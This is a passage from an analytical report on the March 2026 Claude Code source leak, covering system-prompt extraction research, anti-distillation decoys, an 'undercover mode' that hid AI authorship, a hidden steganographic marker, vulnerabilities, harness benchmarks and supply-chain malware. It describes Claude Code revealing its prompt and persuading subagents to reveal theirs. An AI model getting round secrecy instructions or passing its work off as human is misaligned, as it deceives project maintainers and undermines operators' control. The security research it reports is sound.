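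The prompts were available too. A group called Piebald AI had extracted some from the compressed program on npm, but Claude Code would also reveal its system prompt when asked. In *Just Ask*, a study that first appeared in January 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues requested the prompt, and Claude Code immediately produced 6,973 tokens of instructions. Its subagents at first refused to reveal theirs, but Claude Code persuaded them when the researchers told it to try.

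The team then built an automated system that used a coding agent to question 41 commercially available models, and reported success with all of them. Closed models took an average of 4.8 conversational turns, compared with 1.3 for models that community developers had adapted. Defences helped only a little in a separate test on four models. Telling the model to keep its prompt secret reduced the quality of the extracted text by 6.0 percent, and describing the likely attacks in the prompt reduced it by 18.4 percent.

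The researchers usually had no copy of the real prompt, so they judged success by whether repeated attempts and different approaches produced similar text. A model could pass by generating the same plausible but false instructions each time. More than a quarter of the models misidentified their developer, which shows that a model's output about itself can be false.

The evidence for Claude Code is better because the researchers could check part of it. They compared their version of the Explore subagent's prompt with the one from the npm package, and the two scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The wording differed, but the instructions were essentially the same, so Claude Code's prompts were not very secret by the time of the leak.

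Security researchers had also found vulnerabilities in Claude Code without the readable source. Liu and colleagues list four in how it handled permissions and project settings. Three have official identifiers from 2025, so they were on record before the March leak. Anthropic fixed all four within weeks of disclosure.

The source map added the programmers' comments, so the note about the January caching experiment could not have come from the ordinary program. Some switched-off features may also have been visible only in the source map, because a build can drop code behind a "false" flag while the source map can hold the original file in full.

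### What client code cannot reveal

Claude Code is a client, a program on the user's computer that sends requests to a company's servers, where the model runs. The leak therefore could not expose the model's weights, and the client's source code does not show how Anthropic trained the model. A competitor with all 512,000 lines would still have to supply its own model or pay for access to Claude.

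The same limit applies to the model that rates risk. The source shows when Claude Code calls this model and how the program assembles its instructions, but nobody can work out from the client code how the model will rate a particular command.

Anthropic can also screen requests after they arrive. The leaked code cannot show what those checks look for, how often they block requests, or how well they work. This matters for judging the product's safety because Barbaste and colleagues argue that harness makers leave the refusal of harmful requests entirely to the model and the provider's own systems. They report finding no explicit refusal instructions in any of the eleven harnesses' prompts.

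That finding seems too broad for Claude Code. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues obtained instructs the model to help with authorised security testing but to refuse requests for destructive techniques and supply-chain attacks. Anthropic may have changed the prompt between the two studies, or Barbaste and colleagues may have defined refusal instructions more narrowly. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it, and the client code does not reveal how reliably it does.

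The leaked source is also becoming outdated. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206 by July, but Barbaste and colleagues still had only the March source to work from. They compared versions of other harnesses three months apart and found that details such as the number of tools had changed quickly, while the basic structure had mostly stayed the same. The broad account of Claude Code's loop and subsystems is therefore likely to stay accurate for longer than the exact numbers.

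## Safeguards in the code that depended on not being known

Some of Claude Code's safeguards worked best against people who did not know about them, so a leak could make them lose their value in a day, whereas most details of the design lose value gradually as Anthropic changes the product.

Enforcement means stopping an action. If a user forbids Claude Code to delete files, the rule should hold even against an attacker who has read the rule and the code that applies it. Detection means noticing misuse, usually from a telltale sign. A bank that records the serial numbers of its notes may be able to trace a robber who spends them, but a robber who knows about the list can avoid spending them where anyone checks. Publishing sound enforcement code should therefore do a company little harm, while publishing a detection signal can make the signal useless.

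Some detection methods still work after they are made public, because avoiding them limits abusers or costs them money. For example, a company can openly say that it looks for accounts sending unusually many requests. An abuser who wants to stay under the limit then has to send fewer requests or pay for more accounts.

### Decoy tools against distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic objects when rivals distill Claude. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude on a massive scale to train competing models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

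Rivals can buy the outputs instead of collecting them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes proxy services that pass customers' requests on to an AI company, record them and sell the logs as training data. The quality of these services varies. The German research centre CISPA found that a model sold through proxies as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 percent on a set of medical questions, while the model Google provides scored 83.82 percent. Anyone buying these logs already has reason to check them for false data.

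The leaked source contained a setting that would make Anthropic's servers mix descriptions of fake tools with real ones. If a rival trained a model on recorded traffic, the model might try to use tools that do not exist. The safeguard works only if rivals cannot identify the fakes, and after 31 March they knew to look for them.

The leak probably did not destroy the measure, although some developers concluded that it had. The servers supply the decoys, so the client's source did not show what they look like, and Anthropic can change them without releasing new code. The source also did not show whether the setting was on for ordinary users.

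Another measure against distillation depended less on secrecy. Between tool calls, a model often writes a few sentences about what it has found and what it will do next, which is useful training material for a rival. The code allowed Anthropic's servers to return a signed summary in place of this text, so a rival would not get the original even if it knew about the summaries.

### Undercover mode

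Anthropic's staff sometimes use Claude Code on public software projects, where a note describing a change could reveal the code name of an unreleased model. Undercover mode was meant to prevent this. It instructed the model to leave out code names, the phrase "Claude Code" and any mention of being an AI. It also removed the line that normally credits Claude as a co-author, regardless of the user's settings.

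According to *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, only Anthropic's internal builds included the feature, and it turned on automatically when Claude Code could not determine where the project would end up. This default is cautious, since publishing a name by accident harms confidentiality more than hiding one unnecessarily.

Undercover mode was meant to keep code names confidential, and it did not need to be secret to work. An outsider who knows that Anthropic removes code names from its public notes still cannot read them there. The leak revealed names such as Capybara because they were in the source itself.

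The criticism concerned AI authorship. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the developer Alex Kim called the mode "a one-way door" because staff could force it on but not off. Kim thought it reasonable to hide code names but saw a difference between that and making an AI pass as a person. Anthropic did not reply to the magazine's request for comment.

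*Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may have helped Anthropic test advanced models and work with partners. That is a good reason to hide a model's name, but not to hide that an AI wrote the code. A general note such as "written with AI assistance" would have protected the name just as well, so Kim's criticism seems right. The mode's reach was limited because it affected only Anthropic's staff, who were still responsible for what they submitted. But the people running those public projects lost information that might have affected how closely they reviewed a change.

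### The hidden marker

Anthropic added its most controversial detection measure in version 2.1.91 on 2 April, days after the leak, so it was not in the leaked version. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the Reddit user LegitMichel777 with exposing it first. The independent developer Thereallo (2026) inspected version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons and published a detailed analysis in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Neither discovery required another leak, because the code was in the program Anthropic shipped to users.

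The measure applied only to people who sent their requests through an address other than Anthropic's own. Resellers do this, but so do companies with internal gateways and researchers with unusual set-ups. For these users, Claude Code checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, whether the address was on a list of Chinese companies and known proxy services, and whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI lab.

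The program then hid the answers in the system prompt through changes too small for most readers to notice, a form of steganography. Anthropic had also scrambled the lists of names so that a simple text search of the program would not find them.

Three yes-or-no answers allow at most eight different signals, so the marker carried very little information. It contained no files or passwords. People who connected to Anthropic directly received no marker, wherever they were.

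Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, called the marker "an experiment we launched in March". He wrote on X that Anthropic meant it to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He added that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had long intended to remove the marker. He said the next day's release would complete the removal. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the rollback on 1 July.

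Anthropic had published no detailed account of the episode by 7 July, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026). The marker had been in the product since early April, so the US government's decision on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models cannot have prompted it, though Malwarebytes suggests it may have.

Shihipar's account of the marker's purpose fits the code, which looked for the kinds of resellers and labs he described. But if, as he said, better protections had already replaced the marker, Anthropic was risking an embarrassing discovery for little benefit.

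### China's warning to users

On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform run by the country's industry ministry, warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. It said these versions could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without consent, as Li and Chen reported for Reuters. The platform told users to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the code. It also urged organisations to monitor their network traffic more closely, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*.

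Anthropic responded that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). It also said the feature was an anti-abuse experiment, not a backdoor (McCann, 2026, *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*).

The Chinese platform was right that the program reported information without telling users, and its advice to upgrade was sensible. But "backdoor" was misleading, because the word usually means a hidden way into a system. Penligent concludes that the evidence supports claims of a transparency failure, but not claims that the marker gave anyone secret control of developers' machines.

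Anthropic's response did not answer the complaint about consent. A developer outside China who used a listed proxy could also receive a marker. Even if a user has broken the terms of service, it is fair to ask whether a program should disclose what it reports about them.

### Flaws found before and after the leak

Enforcement code can remain effective after publication only if it works as intended. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), researchers reading the leaked code soon reported a flaw in how Claude Code applied prohibitions set by users, and Anthropic fixed it. The flaw predated the leak, but readable source code made it easier to find, both for researchers and for anyone who wanted to exploit it.

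Outsiders had already found serious flaws in Claude Code without the leaked code. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), published on 25 February, describes flaws that researchers at the security company Check Point found in how Claude Code handled a project's configuration files. A malicious project could run commands on a user's computer or steal the key that gives access to the user's Anthropic account. The flaws are listed as CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the second could expose data before the user had confirmed that they trusted the project, in versions before 2.0.65.

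Anthropic had fixed these problems before Check Point published the details. According to Check Point's timeline, as relayed by the machine-written news site Machine Herald (2026), Anthropic released a first fix 36 days after Check Point's initial report in July 2025. It fixed a way around the user's consent 19 days after Check Point reported it in September, and a flaw that allowed the theft of keys 61 days after Check Point reported it in October. A vulnerability tracker's entry on Check Point Research's *Caught in the Hook* listed no known exploitation of CVE-2025-59536 as of 5 November 2026.

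The vulnerability database OSV (2026) lists another flaw, published on 19 March, less than two weeks before the leak. It could put a user into a permissive mode without the usual request to confirm trust. Outside researchers had also reported this flaw, and users with automatic updates had already received the fix.

Keeping the readable source private had not kept researchers out, and it probably would not have stopped a skilled attacker, though it may have slowed them down. The quick discovery after the leak is only weak evidence of this, because thousands of people had suddenly started looking at Claude Code, and that extra attention could explain the discovery just as well.

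A leak also helps outsiders more than Anthropic's engineers, who already had the source and gain nothing from its publication. Suppose, for illustration, that each group finds flaws at a steady rate, and that of every five flaws, Anthropic's engineers are first to find three, outside researchers one and attackers one. If a leak makes both groups of outsiders three times as fast, the relative rates change from 3:1:1 to 3:3:3. Together, the three groups then find flaws 1.8 times as fast, but attackers are first to find 33 percent of them instead of 20 percent.

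On these numbers, the leak both speeds up discovery and creates risk. At real rates, either effect could outweigh the other, especially if a leak attracts many more researchers than attackers. The result also depends on how quickly the company fixes reported flaws and users install the fixes. Automatic updates shorten the second delay, but a company that takes 61 days to fix a flaw gives an attacker plenty of time to find it too.

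### What secrecy can buy

Open design, which relies on keeping only the keys secret, suits Claude Code particularly well, because even the people Anthropic wants to catch have a copy of the program. *Reverse Prompt Engineering for Fun and (no) Profit* (swyx, 2022) makes a similar point about prompts, comparing them to the JavaScript that a website sends to a visitor's browser. Both ship with the product, and outsiders can easily work out what they contain.

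Anthropic's own record supports the argument, since Claude Code's source had already leaked in 2025 and the hidden marker became public without a leak. A safeguard that fails when someone reads the client's code is likely to fail eventually, and the company may not know when it does.

Secrecy can still be useful when it is temporary. The marker was in the product for 89 days before Thereallo's analysis appeared, and during that time Anthropic could in principle have used it to identify resellers and close their accounts. Secrecy also makes an attacker's work harder, since taking apart a compressed program requires more time and skill than reading its source. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that the leaked code was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but did give meaningful insight into how Claude Code enforces permissions and resists abuse.

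The marker's benefit over those 89 days is hard to judge, because Anthropic has not said how many abusers it helped find. Thereallo thinks the benefit was small. He argues that any serious adversary could easily have avoided the marker, so it mostly affected ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. He is convincing about serious adversaries, but it is less certain that the marker mostly affected legitimate developers. Many resellers may be careless, and a signal that takes little effort to add could still be useful even if it catches only them.

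The reply is stronger for detection than for enforcement. When abusers learn to avoid one signal, a company can switch to another. It can also keep a signal secret for longer if the check runs entirely on its own servers. A prohibition that fails once someone has read the code is much worse, because the user keeps relying on it.

Some controls against unauthorised use don't need to be secret. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Anthropic has started asking some customers for a government-issued photo ID and a picture of themselves. Someone without an acceptable ID gains little from knowing about the check in advance. However, people can still borrow or forge identities, and honest customers have to give up some privacy.

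### The cost to users' trust

A hidden measure can catch abusers and still be a mistake, because developers let coding agents read their files and run commands on the assumption that the program does what it appears to do. Thereallo did not consider the marker malicious, but wrote that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". LegitMichel777 called it a fundamental violation of trust and warned that a program with so much access could be abused for remote control or data theft. That risk is a reason to inspect such programs closely, but it is not evidence that Anthropic did either.

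The March leak had already raised a similar concern about a feature that was not a safeguard. Claude Code scanned users' messages for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks", and appeared to log that the user was unhappy. Kim told Scientific American that this did not change the model's responses and only helped Anthropic see whether a release was frustrating people. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more concerned about how a company might later use the information, since data collected for one purpose can end up being used for another.

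The trust Anthropic lost is hard to measure. Alibaba told employees that it would ban Claude Code from 10 July over security concerns, but Alibaba was not neutral. Anthropic had accused it of distillation too, and *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) lists Alibaba's own coding tool, Qoder, among the products that stood to benefit from the Chinese warning. The objections from independent developers are better evidence that Anthropic lost trust, although they do not show how many customers left.

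Anthropic is more open about a different kind of marking. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will support machine-readable marks on what they generate, and describes how the marks work and their limitations. Being open is easier in this case because the marks are meant to help people recognise AI-generated content and Anthropic has signed an EU code that covers them.

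A measure against resellers has to keep some details secret. Anthropic could have kept the list of addresses private and still told users that Claude Code checks for unauthorised proxies and reports the result. Some resellers would have changed their addresses in response, but developers with legitimate gateways would have known what the program was sending about them and could have decided whether to keep using it.

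## What the leaked code was worth to competitors and criminals

The March leak weakened some of Claude Code's safeguards and exposed its source code to Anthropic's competitors and to criminals. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* concluded that rivals now had "a blueprint to replicate Claude Code's capabilities". Later tests of harnesses suggest that a competent rival had much less to gain. Criminals profited from the leak within a day, but more from its publicity than from the code.

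### One takedown notice, 8,100 repositories

Anthropic tried to remove the copies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that shields websites from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly take down material when its owner complains. No judge reviews the complaint first. TechDefused's *Anthropic accidentally triggered GitHub takedowns* reports that GitHub applied Anthropic's notice to about 8,100 repositories. Some were legitimate forks of a Claude Code repository that Anthropic keeps public, and had nothing to do with the leak.

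The error came from the way GitHub groups a repository and its forks into a network. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) announced that copyright owners would have to investigate and list every fork they wanted removed, but GitHub treats large networks differently. A record from GitHub (2025) shows that the company applied an earlier Anthropic notice to all 438 repositories in a network, because the network had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the parent did. The same rule would explain the much larger number in 2026. According to ForkLog, Anthropic said that the repository it had reported was in the same network as Anthropic's own public repository.

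Cherny called the wide removal an accident. According to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest. Anthropic therefore stood by about 1.2 percent of the removals. The Wall Street Journal's figure of more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations", which The Decoder repeated, greatly overstates how many copies of the leak stayed offline.

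*Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks, a figure that counts the copies GitHub users made of the leaked code, whether or not Anthropic later asked for their removal. The security company Zscaler reported more than 82,000 forks for some repositories. It also found the code still available in hundreds of public repositories after Anthropic had begun sending takedown notices. The first version of the takedown had affected thousands of projects that did not contain the leaked code, and the corrected version could not have reached every copy.

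### Rewrites and the copyright question

Some developers had already gone beyond copying the code. In the first hours after the leak, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python and published the result as Claw-Code. It received 100,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, in one day. Jin said free credit from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had helped greatly. Another project, OpenClaude, built on the leaked code itself.

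Claw-Code's disclaimer describes the repository as "now centred on Python source rather than the exposed TypeScript snapshot", which suggests that it once held the leaked files. Some of the forks that people counted as copies of the leak may therefore be copies of the Python rewrite.

To remove Claw-Code through the courts, Anthropic would first have to show that copyright protects the original code. US copyright requires a human author, and Claude reportedly wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) firmly states that the law does not protect code largely created by an AI system. Mondaq's *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright* more cautiously argues that Anthropic may have a valid claim, with significant caveats.

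The cautious view seems better founded. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the leading US case, the applicant had named a machine as the only author of a picture. But Anthropic's engineers decided what to build, gave instructions and chose what to keep, and courts have yet to settle how much such work counts toward authorship. The US Copyright Office has protected the text and arrangement of a comic, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its AI-generated images. By analogy, Anthropic might own the copyright in the parts its staff wrote and in the program's overall arrangement, but not in every function.

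Anthropic would also have to show that the Python version copies protected material. Copyright covers how a program is written, not what it does. Companies that imitate a rival's software therefore sometimes use a "clean room", in which one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen it writes new code from the description. Jenkins doubts that a coding agent working overnight offers the same separation, and thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, an adaptation that needs the owner's permission.

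The project cites independent audits that found no Anthropic source code in it, but no court has compared the two programs. The more of Claude Code that Claude wrote, the less of it copyright may protect, which would weaken any claim by Anthropic that a rewrite copied it.

Venable also lists trade-secret law among the remedies a company should prepare for. It can protect useful information regardless of who or what wrote it, but only while that information stays secret. Anthropic had published this code itself, and thousands of people outside the company had read it. Claw-Code was still online at the end of April.

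A large competitor would be unwise to paste the leaked code into its own product while these questions remain open. Borrowing the ideas would be much safer, so the commercial damage depends mainly on how good those ideas were.

### The same models in three harnesses

If Claude Code's design gave Anthropic a large advantage, a model should solve more problems inside Claude Code than inside a simple harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and six models from Chinese developers. Its three harnesses were Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and the minimal mini-SWE-agent.

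The main comparisons used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with tests that decide whether a solution works. Liu and Han put the 45 hardest problems in one group and 445 of the others in a second. They cut off internet access because agents had been looking up the published fixes.

Liu and Han improved on earlier work mainly by adding a control. A model rarely produces exactly the same output twice, so it may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. They therefore repeated runs of the same model in the same harness and measured how many results changed. On the hard tasks, a repeat changed a median of 13 percent of outcomes. Switching harnesses also changed 13 percent, while switching models changed 26 percent.

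The agent's behaviour followed the same pattern, and the harness apparently had little influence on which files a model edited. Liu and Han compared the sets of files edited in two attempts at a task, with a score of 1 meaning the sets were identical. Repeated runs scored 0.80, runs in different harnesses 0.79, and runs with different models 0.74.

The table shows the percentage of tasks passed in the larger group. Where a cell has two numbers, each is the result of a separate run. The first row covers the 391 tasks that Opus 5.5 completed in all three harnesses.

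| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 84.0 | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 |

Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points across these four models. The 90 percent interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well, ran from −0.9 to +1.2. On this measure, Claude Code, with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, performed about as well as mini-SWE-agent, which has roughly 100.

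The near-zero average may hide differences that cancel out. Claude Code was slightly behind with both Qwen models and about 2 points ahead with Anthropic's own. That lead was not statistically significant after Liu and Han corrected for multiple comparisons, and it did not appear on the hard tasks, where Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. But the data are consistent with Claude having a real advantage of a point or two in its own harness.

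Liu and Han used releases of Claude Code from 2.1.259 onwards, much newer than the leaked 2.1.88. They also ran a release from a year earlier with Claude Opus 5, and it scored within one task of the current version on the hard set. Removing the file-editing tools made just as little difference. These checks suggest that the result does not depend on one version. They are fairly weak, though, because a set of 45 tasks would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time.

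### Where the harness did matter

Some pairings of model and harness work much better than others. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger group, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because of how it handled responses that reached the maximum length. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, nearly all of them failures. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports this explanation, though the increase was not statistically significant.

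With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same harness led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 points on the larger group. A rival that saw one of these results and copied the winning harness could easily have made its own product worse.

Costs varied more than scores. The most expensive harness cost 8 percent more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, and only 3 percent more with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger group. But with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as OpenCode in one run and 4.0 times as much in the next. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and there was no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved.

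Part of the reason is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent used more tokens than the other harnesses despite its short prompt. The model took 141 steps on average in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step sends the growing conversation again.

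### Studies that found larger effects

Other studies have attributed much larger effects to harnesses. Liu and Han cite one in which the best and worst of six harnesses running the same models differed by 23.8 points, and another in which five harnesses running a single model differed by 27.4 points. On their face, these results suggest that a leaked harness could be worth more than a new model.

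Both figures need discounting because most such comparisons run each combination only once, and ten repeats of one unchanged set-up have differed by up to 6 points. Random variation that large can easily create a small lead, but it cannot by itself explain a 24-point gap.

A more serious weakness of the 27.4-point result is that the ranking may partly reflect how well the researchers had connected each harness to the benchmark. A benchmark needs an adapter, software that passes the task to the harness and collects the answer. In that study, one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. That difference of 54.3 points is about twice the spread between the five harnesses. There is no comparable figure for the six-harness study, and some of its spread may well be real.

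Even a real gap between the best and worst harness would mainly show that a bad harness can make a good model perform poorly. Anthropic's large rivals already had working harnesses, so the benchmark Agents' Last Exam is closer to their situation. Scores spanned 4.9 points among five harnesses with the same model and 16.8 points among twelve models in the same harness, though these again came mostly from single runs.

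The best evidence that a particular harness can be valuable is that models fine-tuned on records of work in one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Models without this tuning varied far less. A company that had trained its model on recorded Claude Code sessions would therefore have good reason to want a harness that behaves like Claude Code.

A competitor would not necessarily need the leaked source. Liu and Han ran other companies' models inside the ordinary Claude Code program, using a compatibility layer that translates between the program and the model. And if Anthropic tunes Claude to work well in Claude Code, that advantage is in the model's weights, not the harness.

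### What a pass rate leaves out

A benchmark of this kind checks only whether the final code passes its tests, not whether the agent deleted something along the way, asked for approval at sensible moments, or could resume after a crash. Liu and Han ran every attempt in its own isolated container, where an agent without permission checks could do little harm, but the same agent could erase a week of work on a programmer's laptop.

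Safety and error recovery are much of what separates a production harness from a minimal one, as Barbaste and colleagues argue, so any valuable engineering in the leaked code was probably in those parts. For example, a rival could have learned from how Anthropic handles interrupted sessions or long combined commands. But OpenAI publishes its solutions to many of these problems in Codex, under a licence that lets others use them, which limits what a competitor would pay for Anthropic's.

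The leak also revealed Anthropic's plans, which Axios considered the real news. Knowing that a rival is working on a background agent could help a company decide what to build next. This advantage is short-lived, since Anthropic would have revealed any finished feature by releasing it.

### Did competitors copy the leak?

Harnesses became more alike in the months after March. Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hook events, and Barbaste and colleagues found that it also gained a tool for importing Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands added support for reading Claude Code's plugin format.

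The copied material suggests a source other than the leak, even though the timing fits. Users write hooks and plugins themselves, so Anthropic has to tell them the event names and plugin format. Session records and settings are files on the user's own computer. A competitor could have copied all of this without seeing the leaked source.

It also had an ordinary commercial reason to do so. A company that has written fifty hooks for Claude Code will switch to Codex more readily if those hooks need little rewriting. Makers of word processors have long supported each other's file formats for the same reason.

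The imitation by Codex and OpenHands gives no good reason to think their developers used the leaked source. Evidence of copying might be a distinctive internal name, an unusual numerical limit, or a design that appears only in the unreleased features. Claw-Code and OpenClaude clearly descend from the leak, but they are community projects.

Researchers have most clearly benefited from the leaked code. An earlier comparison of coding agents left out Claude Code because its source was unavailable, but Barbaste and colleagues included it by using the circulating copy.

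### Malware sold as the leak

Within a day of the leak, by 1 April, criminals were using GitHub repositories to offer the "leaked" Claude Code with malware inside. Zscaler found one that promised a working version with enterprise features unlocked and no message limits. The repository appeared near the top of Google's results for searches such as "leaked Claude Code".

People who ran the download got two malicious programs. Vidar steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the session tokens that keep a user logged in to websites. GhostSocks sends other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer, which lets criminals hide their location.

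TrendAI's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* traces the operation to February 2026, before the leak, and reports that the same malware was disguised as more than 25 products, including a voice changer, a 3D-printing program and GitHub Copilot. When GitHub removed an account, the operators opened another and often changed the product they impersonated. TrendAI's researchers write that the attackers needed the hype around the leak, not the source code itself.

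Their evidence supports that judgement, since the malicious program was essentially the same under every name. TrendAI found 104 repositories with related keywords created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two were malicious. Even one malicious repository can reach many people if it appears near the top of a search page, and the number of victims is unknown.

Zscaler also warned that criminals could use the source itself, either by hiding malicious code in a working copy of Claude Code or by studying its permission logic to make attacks through malicious projects more reliable. Both are plausible, and researchers found a flaw within days by reading the code. But the malware Zscaler documented was the fake download, which didn't depend on the leaked code being useful.

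### The malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace

A more serious impersonation came seven months later. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, runs a marketplace for extensions, including Anthropic's extension for Claude Code. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the marketplace offered a maliciously altered version of that extension, version 2.1.313, for about eleven hours on 29 October 2026. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. The Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists version 2.1.312 as malicious.

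The fake leak had depended on people searching for leaked code and running a file from a stranger. These users had only installed or updated a well-known product from the marketplace built into their editor.

The altered extension collected details about the computer and its user and tried to create a backdoor for the attackers. The attempt would have failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights and the malicious code contained errors. But the extension still left the attackers' access key on the computer, along with programs that kept trying to connect. Because uninstalling the extension might not be enough, Cursor told affected users to clean their machines and replace any credentials the attackers might have reached.

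Cursor removed the extension, temporarily shut down the whole marketplace, replaced its own keys and rebuilt the service. It also had the hosting company take the attackers' server offline. An audit found no other altered extensions, and Cursor had no evidence that Anthropic's official distribution was affected. Cursor did not explain in its notice how the attackers got their version into the marketplace, which is the most important fact for judging whose defences failed.

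The attackers almost certainly did not need the March source. They modified `extension.js`, a file that every user of the extension receives, and they could add their own code to it without understanding the rest. Version 2.1.313 was also hundreds of version numbers past the leaked release. The attackers needed a familiar name and a way to publish under it, and a company can lose control of both even if its source code never leaks.

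## How poisoned software packages reached OpenAI's developers in 2026

In the spring of 2026, months before the Cursor incident, attackers twice published altered versions of popular JavaScript libraries, and both times the altered code ran inside OpenAI. The first attack put OpenAI's certificate for signing Mac apps at risk. In the second, the attackers took credentials from some of OpenAI's private repositories.

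### From a public package to private code

Most programs rely on packages of code that other people wrote, called dependencies. A developer lists the packages a program needs, and a tool such as npm downloads them along with their own dependencies. A project that lists twenty packages can end up with hundreds, most of which nobody on the team has chosen or read.

A package can also include a script that npm runs automatically during installation. Legitimate packages use these scripts to finish their setup. A malicious script can search the computer immediately, even if the developer never uses the package.

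What the script finds depends on where it runs. A programmer's computer usually holds login sessions and keys that open the company's private repositories, while a build pipeline may hold the credentials for signing and publishing the company's products. Malware can copy these credentials and send them to the attackers, who can then log in as the programmer or the pipeline. They can read the code in private repositories and search it for more credentials. Some malware is also a worm, meaning it spreads by itself, and uses stolen publishing rights to add itself to the victim's own packages.

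### The Axios compromise of 31 March

Axios is a library that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* puts its downloads at over 100 million a week. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) gives a much lower figure of over 3 million, and reports that 174,000 npm packages depend on Axios.

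The attackers reached all of these users by deceiving one person, the lead maintainer. According to the maintainer's account, carried on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), they used impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting to get remote-control malware onto the maintainer's computer. The malware gave them the login for the npm account.

The attackers published Axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, less than two hours after Anthropic uploaded the faulty Claude Code release, though nothing connects the two events. They left the library's own source code unchanged and only added a dependency that installed the malware. The dependency's name was similar to that of a well-known encryption library.

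When a researcher reported the problem on GitHub, the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the first two reports. Another maintainer lacked the permissions to lock that account out and had to contact npm directly. According to Datadog Security Labs, the malicious version worked for about three hours before npm stepped in.

On 10 April 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* that a build workflow had downloaded and run the compromised Axios version 1.14.1. The workflow was part of the process for signing Mac apps and had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the web browser Atlas.

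OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in its own workflow, which identified a component by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of by the fingerprint of one exact version. The workflow also set no minimum age for new packages. Even a one-day minimum would have kept out version 1.14.1, which npm removed the same morning.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, based mainly on when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. Outsiders cannot check this without the workflow's logs. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, so its users' safety did not depend on the conclusion being right.

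### Why a stolen certificate threatens users

According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, a Mac by default runs an app from outside the App Store only if the developer signed it with a certificate issued by Apple and Apple notarized it. Apple notarizes an app after scanning a copy and finding no known malware.

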